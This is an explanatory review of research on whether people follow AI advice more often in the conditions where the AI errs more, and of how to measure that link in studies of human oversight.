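# Does human deference to AI rise in the same conditions where AI accuracy falls?

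## What does it mean for deference to rise as AI accuracy falls?

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. For example, a program may mark a suspicious patch on an X-ray, recommend a route or estimate the risk of a loan. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. Policymakers increasingly ask for such oversight, which makes users what *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) calls the last line of defence against AI failures. Oversight can prevent these failures only if people stop following the AI when it is wrong. Both the AI's accuracy and people's readiness to follow it vary with circumstances, and the question is whether people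 follow it more readily in the same circumstances where it is less accurate.

Satellite navigation is one example. Its directions are sound on most trips, and a driver close to home can spot the occasional bad one. One driver followed her device into a swamp in a place she did not know. "I don't know the area at all", she explained afterwards. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) collects 158 news reports of serious incidents involving navigation devices, including hers. Among incidents with an identified technical cause, 53% involved missing or wrong facts about the road, such as its surface, its width or the height of a bridge. Among incidents where it was known whether the driver was local, 78% involved a stranger to the area. So devices that work well on ordinary roads sent people along badly mapped ones, and most of those people lacked the local knowledge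 to object.

This evidence is only suggestive. People probably use navigation more when they are away from home, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, so strangers would appear more often in the news reports even if they were no more likely than locals to follow bad directions. The collection also includes only trips that went wrong, so it leaves out drivers who saw the water and turned round, and strangers who followed good directions safely to their hotels.

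A rescue on Mount Shasta in California in August 2026 was similar, but involved a language model instead of a satnav. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), three novice hikers relied heavily on Google's assistant Gemini for their route and packing list. The sheriff's office said that Gemini had advised far less food and water than the group needed, especially once a planned eight-hour ascent turned into several days on the mountain. An experienced climber would probably have noticed the shortfall. But the group also reached the summit at seven in the evening, seven hours after the recommended turnaround time, so the advice was not the only problem. A single rescue also cannot show whether Gemini makes more mistakes about remote mountains than about easy walks.

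### Basic terms

Deference, or reliance, means acting on an AI's advice instead of one's own judgement. This behaviour is distinct from trust, which is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

The following rate is the share of cases in which a person adopts the AI's advice. Counting every agreement with the AI inflates this rate, because a doctor who would have reached the same diagnosis alone has not deferred. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants therefore gave a first judgement, saw the advice, and could then revise their answer. The best measure uses only cases where the first judgement differed from the advice.

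The AI error rate is the share of cases in which the AI's advice is wrong, and overreliance is following wrong advice, whatever the cause. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) warn in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that talk of over-reliance can lead designers to blame complacent users and prescribe training when the cause may be something else. For instance, a tool that raises many false alarms can take up so much of a radiologist's time that they don't finish searching the image and miss a cancer, without having followed any advice.

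Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid's advice, or its lack of a warning, over contrary evidence. It can lead people to follow a wrong instruction (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the aid gave no warning (an error of omission). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives.

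The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, so an inflated opinion of the machine cannot be the whole explanation. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still gave more correct responses than those without it, about 89 against 84. Both errors also occur in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes radiologists who accepted wrong ratings of mammograms (breast X-rays) and others who overlooked cancers that the AI had failed to mark.

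Overreliance is broader than automation bias, which requires that contrary evidence be available. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot who follows a navigation instruction even though the flight instruments visibly contradict it. If nothing contradicted the bad instruction, the pilot would still be over-relying on it but would not show automation bias. The paper also distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which a person never consults the evidence, from a strong form, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. These distinctions are harder to draw in unfamiliar surroundings, because a newcomer may see the evidence but not know how to read it.

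A condition is a circumstance that a group of cases share, such as time pressure, a foreign city or poor image quality. An out-of-distribution case is one unlike the data on which the AI learned its task. The EDPS gives the example of a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla in autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, a combination of lighting and obstacle that was rare in its training data. The EDPS also calls it a mistake to assume that a system will recognise such a case and hand control to a person. Even a system that detects its own high uncertainty may have no way to pass the decision on. Without a handover, the person gets advice that looks much like the system's usual advice.

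### Three claims that are easy to confuse

There is plenty of evidence that people sometimes follow wrong advice. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to an AI whose advice was usually wrong nearly eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgement. When accuracy earned no reward, participants with the AI answered more questions than a comparison group without it and got fewer of them right, so some must have given up correct answers for wrong ones. These results would hold even if participants followed the AI just as often on questions it answered well. They therefore show how much people followed the AI, but do not establish that deference rises as accuracy falls.

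People can follow AI more in some conditions than in others even when its accuracy stays the same. In the same experiments, participants who earned a reward for accuracy sought the advice less often and overrode it more, though the reward did not affect the AI's answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's advice, from an overall recommendation alone to one with explanations and a breakdown by type of input. The share of appropriate decisions about whether to rely on the AI rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but participants had not become better at telling good advice from bad. The change was almost exactly what would be expected if they had simply agreed with the AI more often, regardless of whether its advice was good. Agreeing more often improved the result because the AI was usually right, and a participant who overrode it was more than twice as likely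 to introduce an error as to correct one.

Raees and Papangelis come closer to the question. They report that people who lack expertise rely more on AI as a task becomes more complex. Complexity may well make the AI less accurate, but a study that records only people's behaviour cannot show whether it does.

The claim is that people follow AI advice more often in the same conditions where the AI makes more errors. Testing it means measuring both rates across the same set of conditions and checking whether they rise and fall together. We call the degree to which they do so the reliance-error covariance. Neither of the other two claims implies this one. People might follow wrong advice at the same rate in every condition, or they might follow advice most at the end of a long shift while the AI's errors are concentrated in a few unusual cases that can arrive at any hour.

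### What separate averages hide

An organisation checking whether its oversight works will often measure the AI's error rate and how often staff accept its advice, and find both figures tolerable. Both figures can be accurate without revealing that staff accept the advice more often in the conditions where the AI is more often wrong.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) works through an example with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The numbers are illustrative but were chosen to be realistic in size. Of the cancers in the screened population, 90% are easy to see and 10% are difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. The human reader misses 14% of easy cancers when the software marks them and 18% when it doesn't. For difficult cancers, the reader misses 40%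 when the software marks them and 90% when it doesn't. The software is therefore more likely to miss a difficult cancer, and missing one also raises the reader's chance of error by more.

Multiplying the software's average miss rate by its average effect on the reader gives an estimate that its failures add about 9 missed cancers per 1,000. Calculating the easy and difficult groups separately gives about 23. The same pattern makes improving the software more useful on the difficult cases, even though there are far fewer of them. Cutting its misses tenfold on those cases lowers the overall share of missed cancers from 18.9% to 17.1%, while the same cut on the easy cases lowers it only to 18.7%.

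The averages would also make the combined system look worse than it is if the software failed mainly on cancers that readers would catch regardless. Strigini and colleagues caution that a reader and a program may miss the same cancers because those cancers are hard for both, even if neither influenced the other. This is a strong reason to record what people think before they see the advice.

### Stress, novelty and uncertainty

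Stress, novelty and uncertainty are different kinds of difficulty, and each can affect the person, the AI or both.

Stress means demands that strain a person's capacity, such as time pressure, fatigue, danger or too many tasks at once. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), which compares how the US Army and Navy run two missile-defence systems, concludes that good organisational policy can reduce automation bias but that mishaps remain possible, especially when users are under stress. Software does not tire, as Sánchez notes, and a diagnostic model given the same input produces the same output at the end of a night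 shift as at the start. A deadline slows or shortens a person's checking but need not affect the model. The exception is an emergency that also alters the data, such as an engine fire that hurries the crew and may feed unusual readings to the automation.

A case can be new to the person, to the AI or to both. A tourist lost in central Paris doesn't know the city, but the satnav's map covers it in detail. A farmer whose lane flooded last night knows about the water, but the satnav's map doesn't show it. The white truck of 2016 was probably closer to the farmer's case, since a truck crossing the road is familiar to a human driver. A case is out-of-distribution only when it is new to the AI, but people lack the knowledge to challenge the AI's advice only when the case is new to them. When a road is new to both, the driver can end up in the swamp.

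Uncertainty is a lack of information that would settle the answer. It can affect only the person, as when a junior doctor hesitates over a textbook case that a model classifies easily, or only the AI, as when a car's camera can't read a damaged road sign that the driver may still be able to read. Both are uncertain when a scan is blurred, or when an outcome is hard for anyone to predict, in which case more skill or computing may not help much.

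These conditions overlap in practice. A driver who is lost at night and late for a ferry faces all three at once. Researchers still have to treat them separately, because an experiment that puts a clock on the screen tests the effect of time pressure, not of unfamiliar cases, and the answer may well differ between conditions.

For any of these conditions, there are three possibilities. The rate at which people follow the AI and the AI's error rate may rise together, in which case human oversight is weakest where people most need it, and separate averages of the two rates make it look safer than it is. The two rates may be unrelated, in which case the averages represent oversight fairly. Or they may move in opposite directions because people grow wary in the conditions where the AI makes more errors, which would make human oversight better than the averages suggest. Even if the two rates rise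 together, following the AI is not necessarily a mistake, since a person who is unsure of the answer may do worse alone than with an AI that has become less accurate.

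## Why might both happen at once, and when is deferring still right?

Suppose a solicitor uses an AI to translate contracts from a language she reads fairly well. On a standard lease, she and the AI both make few mistakes. Then a client sends her a deed from the 1920s, full of obsolete legal terms. The AI probably learned from few such documents, so it makes more mistakes. The solicitor recognises fewer of the words and doubts her own reading. Checking a clause used to take her a minute, but now it takes an hour with old dictionaries. The translation reads as smoothly as the lease did, so she sees no sign of trouble. Her doubt, the slower checking and the smooth translation could each lead her to accept more of the AI's work when more of it is wrong.

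### How the two rates could rise together

The deed is hard for both the solicitor and the AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) examined how common this is by comparing people and AI models on 3,957 questions, which included checking facts and spotting deceptive replies or unsafe plans. Panels of three people, voting without help, answered 62.5% correctly, and Anthropic's model Sonnet answered 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. The panels were right on about 76% of the questions that Sonnet answered correctly and on 37% of those it got wrong. So people tend to be weakest where the AI is weakest, though the overlap is far from complete. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between the errors of two different models.

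The usual signs that a question is hard are a poor guide to how well an AI will answer it. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six datasets by how often models failed them. They compared this ranking with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, length and expert ratings. Most of the correlations were weak, and some changed sign. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in one set of maths problems and -0.08 in another. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which covers the marking of short school answers, similarly reports that the questions human markers disagreed on were not reliably the ones that language models marked badly. Both works use indirect measures of human difficulty, while Shi and colleagues counted people's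 actual mistakes, which is closer to what matters here. But the weak correlations mean that the solicitor can't tell from the look of a document how well the AI will handle it.

Difficulty must also affect how people see their own ability. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) tested an account, developed by Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray, in which people weigh their trust in automation against their self-confidence and use the automation when trust is higher. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, chose between manual and automatic control, and rated both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model that combined these two ratings with each operator's individual bias explained 61% to 87% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers.

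A hard case can therefore raise reliance on the AI even if it lowers trust. Say the solicitor's trust in the AI falls from 8 out of 10 to 6 when she sees the deed, while her confidence in her own reading falls from 9 to 4. She now trusts the AI more than herself, so she is more likely to rely on it.

Later experiments give this account weaker support. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), students dispatched trucks from a simulated warehouse while matching package codes. When the codes became harder to tell apart, students dispatched fewer trucks on time (57% against 63%), but their confidence hardly changed, and they did not turn on an automatic alert more often. In another experiment, participants looked for hostile ships among 2, 15 or 28 on a screen. Between 2 and 15 ships, their self-confidence fell and they used the automation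 more, although their accuracy, corrected for guessing, did not change. Between 15 and 28, their accuracy changed, but their self-confidence and use of the automation did not change much. People seem to have used the automation more when the task felt harder.

In that experiment, the gap between trust and self-confidence explained only about 10% of the variation in use. Lee's figures are much higher partly because Lee modeled each operator over time and allowed for individual biases, so the two results are not directly comparable.

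Even a confident person may accept advice because checking it is too much work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats overreliance as a choice between engaging with the task, by solving it alone or verifying the AI's answer, and simply relying on the AI. Engaging takes time and mental effort but catches errors. People choose whichever option seems to offer the better balance of effort and benefit, so overreliance should increase when checking is harder and decrease when a correct answer is more valuable.

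The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. When they saw only the suggestion, they accepted wrong ones more often on medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than on easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the AI's route led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions on the hardest mazes (50 by 50), where following a line is much easier than searching for a path. It made no clear difference on medium mazes, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Directions in words ("left, up, right") took more effort to check than a highlighted route, and people who got them accepted more wrong suggestions. In a small exploratory study, the highlight turned blue wherever the AI's route went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

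Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the model predicts. The AI was right 80% of the time, so checking could improve the answer in at most one maze in five. A check was therefore worth up to 10 cents on average with the larger bonus, but only up to a fifth of a cent with the smaller one, which is too little for most people to search a 50-by-50 maze.

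The maze studies test only when people defer to the AI, because the researchers held its accuracy at 80% throughout and spread its errors evenly over short, medium and long routes. Their highlights also showed the AI's mistakes faithfully, which real explanations often fail to do. Vasconcelos said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few explanation techniques that people can check with substantially less work than doing the task itself.

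By the same arithmetic, a check becomes more valuable as the AI's error rate rises. If the AI were right only half the time, a check could be worth up to 25 cents. People who knew that the AI was making more errors would therefore have a reason to check more, and this could offset the extra effort. But they often can't tell, because wrong advice can sound as confident as right advice. Shi and colleagues measured how well models' stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time and Google's Gemini's was higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A confident answer is some evidence that the AI is right, but many wrong answers are stated just as confidently.

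Displaying an AI's confidence can even make people less accurate. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 people to identify objects in distorted images, then showed them an AI's answer and let them revise their own. People changed their answers more often as the distortion increased. When people worked with a weak AI, seeing its confidence raised the odds of a change by 56% and lowered the odds of a correct final answer by 23%. With the most accurate AI, the display lowered the odds of a change by 30% and raised the odds of a correct answer by 14%. The weak AI's stated confidence was also the furthest from its real accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether low accuracy or poor calibration caused the harm.

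### Why people might pull back instead

Some failures are obvious, unlike a fluent mistranslation. If the translation breaks off mid-sentence or swaps the buyer and the seller, the solicitor has good reason to reread the rest. In Lee's experiments, a fault affected operators' trust for several trials afterwards, and operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. If hard conditions mostly produce obvious errors like these, people will follow the AI less as its error rate rises. The blue line in the maze study had the same effect within a single case.

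The plant experiments were small and may not generalise. A related pasteuriser study by Muir and Moray had six participants in each experiment, according to Patton. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that study, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021). It classes the attempt as a failure because the pattern of results differed.

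People may also think machines suit routine work and take over when a case looks strange, much as some forecasters reject algorithms in unpredictable fields. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) conclude from earlier research that trust affects how much people rely on automation, so this general suspicion could reduce reliance before the AI makes a visible mistake. This suspicion would protect people only if the cases that look strange to them were also the ones where the AI is weak, which will often be untrue given the weak correlations that Kordi and colleagues found.

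Finally, an overloaded person may ignore advice, since reading and weighing it takes attention. According to Patton's review of earlier research, people usually depend more on automation as tasks get harder, but some experiments show the opposite. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) disturbed a simulated plant so that operators struggled to control it by hand. Very few switched to automatic control, and the operators persisted with manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. Effort can't explain this, because switching on the automation took as many keystrokes as a manual command. When the automation was at fault instead, operators did take over. People who behave like this rely less on the machine when it fails, as oversight requires, but they also refuse its help when they are failing themselves.

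### When more deference is the right choice

Those operators should have deferred more. People can also be right to defer more to an AI that has become less accurate, if their own accuracy has fallen further. The right level of deference depends on the AI advantage, which is the AI's accuracy minus the unaided person's accuracy in the same condition.

In a hypothetical example, a trainee and a specialist use the same AI. On routine cases, the AI is right 95% of the time, and each person working alone is right 90% of the time. On difficult cases, the AI's accuracy drops to 70%, the trainee's to 50%, and the specialist's to 85%.

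| | AI accuracy | Trainee alone | AI advantage over trainee | Specialist alone | AI advantage over specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 95% | 90% | +5 points | 90% | +5 points |
| Difficult cases | 70% | 50% | +20 points | 85% | -15 points |

The trainee should defer more on difficult cases than on routine ones, and the specialist should defer less. When person and AI disagree, switching to the AI's answer gains a correct decision if only the AI is right and loses one if only the person is right. The net gain from switching every time equals the AI's accuracy minus the person's, however much their errors overlap. For the trainee, that is a gain of 5 correct decisions per 100 routine cases and 20 per 100 difficult ones. The specialist also gains 5 per 100 routine cases but loses 15 per 100 difficult ones.

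The trainee does better by following the AI in both conditions. But overriding the AI lowers accuracy more, on average, when the cases are difficult, so a trainee who sometimes overrides it has more reason to stop. This trainee would still accept 30 wrong answers per 100 difficult cases, compared with 5 per 100 easier ones. An auditor who counted only accepted errors would conclude that overreliance had risen sixfold, even though the trainee was making better decisions than they could have made alone.

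Reliance should therefore track the AI advantage, not AI accuracy alone. A positive reliance-error covariance is harmful when people defer more in conditions where the AI has lost its advantage over them, as it has over the specialist. When they behave like the trainee, deferring more is sensible even though the AI makes more errors. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how well people do without the AI in each condition.

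People can sometimes judge well when to defer to an AI. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted images into 16 categories, such as cat, truck and oven. An AI's answer and its confidence appeared beside three-quarters of the images. Each person worked with one of three AIs: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Participants' accuracy improved with all three. It also came close to a theoretical ceiling, including on images where their own confidence was low. The ceiling counted an image as correct if either the person or the AI would have identified it.

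The AI was also less accurate on those low-confidence images, so this shared difficulty could have led to overreliance. Yet participants did far better on them than if they had always taken the AI's answer. The researchers suggest three reasons: most people are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure, rating their own confidence made participants reflect, and they learned the correct answer after every image. The stakes were also low. Because the AI's answer was visible from the start, the researchers had to use the images shown without it to infer how people would have answered alone.

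Feedback alone is probably not enough. Patton's participants also learned whether they had found the right ship, but in the experiment that examined this, their use of the automation did not correlate significantly with their unaided accuracy or with how much the automation improved it. The ship task was new to them, whereas people have been recognising cats and ovens all their lives. Someone who knows their own ability well can use self-doubt as a rough measure of the AI's advantage over them. The solicitor with her first 1920s deed is more like Patton's participants, because the task is new to her.

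She also has little idea how accurate the AI is on such documents. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a rational person in this position can be sure of benefiting from an AI's estimate. If the AI's errors tend to run in the opposite direction to the person's, even a weak AI is sure to help, provided that the person gives its estimate a small enough weight. If the errors run in the same direction, the AI is sure to help only when

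γ < δ × (the share of variation in the person's own estimates that is noise).

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person thinks possible, and δ is the smallest covariance they think possible between the AI's estimates and the truth. If δ is 0.4 and half the variation in the person's estimates is noise, they can tolerate a γ of up to 0.2. If only a tenth is noise, the limit falls to 0.04. Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social-science questions and found that the errors were positively correlated. Prompting the models to look for what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently eliminate it. When people and AI find the same questions hard, the AI is therefore less useful as a second opinion, and the case for using it depends on how unreliable the person is.

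A positive AI advantage also doesn't make it right to accept every answer. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed experiments in which 1,621 people received an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply. People with the advice did better on average than people without it, but worse on every question the AI got wrong. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement possible for someone who always knew whose answer to choose.

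Conversation gave better results in a second dataset, where 667 people answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning alone and then while chatting with one of two older language models. The gains were largest on the hardest questions, and people improved even on questions the model could not solve by itself. The weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, was right only 39% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people working alone. Its AI advantage was therefore negative, and anyone who simply adopted its answers would have done worse on average. But people who talked problems through with it improved by about 16 percentage points.

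## How can the link between deference and error be measured?

An AI's mistake gets past its overseer when the advice is wrong and the person follows it in the same case. Let F stand for "the person follows the advice" and W for "the advice is wrong", each counted as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since F × W equals 1 only when both things happen, the average of the product is the share of cases that end in a followed error. Rearranging gives

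P(F and W) = P(F) × P(W) + Cov(F, W).

P(F) is the overall following rate and P(W) is the overall AI error rate. An organisation that multiplies these two rates correctly estimates how often people follow wrong AI advice only if the covariance is zero.

Software engineers met the same problem when they wrote several versions of a program so that one could compensate for another's faults. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* starts from the finding that separately developed versions fail together more often than chance, then shows that versions built by different methods could in theory fail together less often than chance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* explains that the outcome depends on a covariance factor, which can be negative. In human oversight, the person acts as the second version, and the mammogram calculation by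 Strigini and colleagues uses the same idea.

### Splitting the covariance

The covariance between following and error can arise within a condition or between conditions. Write r(c) for the following rate in condition c and e(c) for the AI error rate there. Then

Cov(F, W) = average over conditions of Cov(F, W within c) + Cov(r(c), e(c)).

The average within conditions reflects case-level discrimination. In any one condition, the covariance equals

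e(c) × (1 − e(c)) × (following rate on wrong advice − following rate on correct advice).

Within a single condition, the covariance between relying on the AI's advice and that advice being wrong is negative when people reject wrong advice more readily than correct advice, and zero when they can't tell the two apart. The reliance-error covariance, Cov(r(c), e(c)), is measured across conditions, where r(c) is the rate at which people rely on the AI in condition c and e(c) is the AI's error rate in that condition. It is positive when the two rates rise together. Both measures are needed because someone could be good at spotting bad advice within each condition and still rely on the AI most in the condition where it errs most.

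Suppose that 80% of cases are routine, with an AI error rate of 5%, and 20% are unfamiliar, with an error rate of 30%. The overall error rate is 10%. Suppose also that people can't tell which individual answers are wrong within either type of case. Then, for a given average level of reliance, the number of AI errors they accept depends only on the covariance between reliance and error, meaning how much more or less they rely on the AI in unfamiliar cases than in routine ones.

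| How following changes on unfamiliar cases | Following rate, routine | Following rate, unfamiliar | Average following rate | Followed errors, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 60% | 85% | 65% | 7.5% |
| Stays the same | 65% | 65% | 65% | 6.5% |
| Falls | 70% | 45% | 65% | 5.5% |

In the top row, followed errors in routine cases make up 0.8 × 0.60 × 0.05 = 2.4% of all cases, and those in unfamiliar cases make up 0.2 × 0.85 × 0.30 = 5.1%. Average reliance and the average error rate are the same in all three rows, so multiplying them gives 6.5% each time. Over 10,000 cases, the rows actually produce 750, 650 and 550 followed errors. The gap is wider among unfamiliar cases alone, where 25.5% end in a followed error in the top row and 13.5% in the bottom row.

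People could cancel the extra errors in the top row by distinguishing wrong advice from correct advice case by case. They would have to follow wrong advice 12.5 percentage points less often than correct advice in both conditions, with the same overall following rates. Followed errors would then return to 6.5%.

The size of the covariance also depends on how common each condition is. With two conditions, it is the product of their shares, the difference in following rates and the difference in error rates. In the top row, that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1 percentage point. With the same following and error rates, the covariance would be about 1.6 points in an experiment with equal numbers of routine and unfamiliar cases, and 0.3 points in a workplace where only 5% of cases were unfamiliar. Experimenters who balance their conditions therefore need to reweight the results by how often each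 condition occurs in practice.

### Why agreement is a poor measure of deference

Counting every agreement with the AI as deference overstates deference, and the overstatement can be larger on harder cases. Suppose people working alone on yes-or-no questions are wrong on 10% of routine cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and these rates are the same whether or not the AI is wrong. Because each question has only one wrong answer, they would match the AI's wrong answers 10% of the time on routine cases and 40% of the time on unfamiliar ones. A study that counted these matches as overreliance would find four times as much of it on unfamiliar cases, even though no one had seen the AI's advice.

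In ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the definition of overreliance included people who gave a wrong answer, saw the same wrong answer from the AI and kept their own. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leave such cases out. The usual alternative is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of times people switch to the AI's answer divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards the AI's figure.

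Counting only disagreements also changes the AI's error rate among the cases counted. Suppose that, for the hypothetical trainee and specialist from earlier, all questions are yes-or-no and human and AI errors are unrelated within each condition. The AI's overall error rate rises from 5% on routine cases to 30% on difficult ones. But when the trainee disagrees with the AI, the AI is wrong 32% of the time on routine cases and 30% on difficult ones, because the trainee is also much less accurate on difficult cases. When the specialist disagrees with the AI, the AI is wrong 32% of the time on routine cases and 71% on difficult ones.

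The error rate among disagreements therefore reflects the AI advantage more than the AI's accuracy. Studies should report both versions, since both are useful. Comparing the following rate in disagreements with the AI's overall error rate shows whether deference and error rise together. However, to calculate the number of followed errors from the identity, researchers must count F and W over the same set of cases.

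### A design that measures both rates

In a sound experiment, researchers sort real cases into conditions before anyone looks at how the AI did on them. Participants first judge each case without the AI, then see advice from a working AI model and give a final decision. The researchers need to know the correct answers so that they can calculate how often participants follow the AI, the AI error rate and the AI advantage in each condition.

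Measuring the link requires errors that the model makes on its own. Researchers often control the errors instead, and seven of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used a simulated AI. Schemmer and colleagues used a real model that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 86% accuracy, but they chose the reviews so that the model was right on only half of those participants saw. This gave them many more errors to study, and it also meant that they set the error rate themselves.

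Fixing the AI's error rate can help researchers isolate what makes people defer, which is a narrower question. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed photographs and technical specifications. The researchers kept its accuracy at 75% both when the two assessments agreed and when they conflicted. Showing participants that the assessments agreed made them follow the advice more, even though agreement was no sign of accuracy. But because accuracy was the same in both conditions, the covariance between reliance and error across them had to be zero. If agreement does go with higher accuracy in a working system, the same behaviour would lead people to follow fewer errors.

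Planted errors can also be easier or harder to notice than a model's real errors. AI benchmarks, by contrast, measure how accuracy changes across conditions but not whom the errors would mislead. Combining a benchmark with a separate study of human behaviour works only if both cover the same kinds of case.

Stress from a deadline contributes to the link between deference and error only when deadlines and difficult cases tend to occur together. A randomly assigned deadline doesn't change the AI's error rate, so even if it made people follow the AI much more often, deference and error would not covary. An experiment can test routine and unfamiliar cases, each with and without a deadline, but researchers need records from real workplaces to estimate how often each combination occurs.

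Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice may change how much they defer to it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that people may anchor on their initial guess, and that in many real decisions they make no independent judgement before seeing the advice. Someone who has just committed to an answer may defer less than someone who sees the AI's answer at once. A second group that sees the advice from the start would help researchers estimate this effect.

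The experiment also needs a control group that never sees the advice. People sometimes correct themselves on a second look, and without a control group, researchers would credit the AI with those corrections. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows how a control group changes the interpretation of a result. The paper examines 122 questions from a low-confidence subset, 46 that a model had answered correctly and 76 that it had answered wrongly. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. On those it got wrong, accuracy was 5.3 points higher than in the unaided group, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper interprets this contrast as a sign of overreliance and reports that participants adopted incorrect AI answers more often than not. But the comparison gives no evidence that the help made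 people less accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and many of them would have answered those questions wrongly without it.

The unaided results are also needed to judge whether deference did harm. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) illustrates this with simulated users. On hard tasks, overreliance was higher with a poor AI (0.280) than with a good one (0.119), but regret, the simulation's measure of the loss from reliance errors, was lower (0.167 against 0.441). With the poor AI, the users' own answers were also poor, so following bad advice did less harm. Because the users were simulated, this shows only that overreliance can be higher where regret is lower.

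### What the existing measures capture

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that many recent experiments use. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the correct answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 100% on both.

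RAIR and RSR need to be read together. In the hotel-review experiment, 200 people judged 16 reviews each. Without explanations, they gave way to correct advice 29.6% of the time (the RAIR) and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time (an RSR of 71.9%). The paper took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but since the two rates are almost equal, people seem to have been reluctant to change their minds at all. When the interface highlighted the words that had influenced the model, people gave way to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, a difference of about 8 percentage points, so they distinguished slightly between the two.

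On yes-or-no questions, this gap equals RAIR + RSR − 1. It is the case-level discrimination in the covariance formula, measured among disagreements. If an intervention raises RAIR and lowers RSR by the same amount, the gap stays the same and people have only become more willing to switch. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar pattern, in which explanations with examples increased RAIR and reduced RSR compared with explanations based on features of the case.

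RAIR and RSR can be calculated separately for each condition. In the same study, participants with high ability scored better on both measures when cases were more complex, by somewhere between 1 and 16 points for RAIR and between 0 and 12 for RSR. This is evidence that able participants, at least, were better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice on complex cases. It doesn't determine the sign of the reliance-error covariance, which depends on how often people followed the AI overall and how often it was wrong at each level of complexity.

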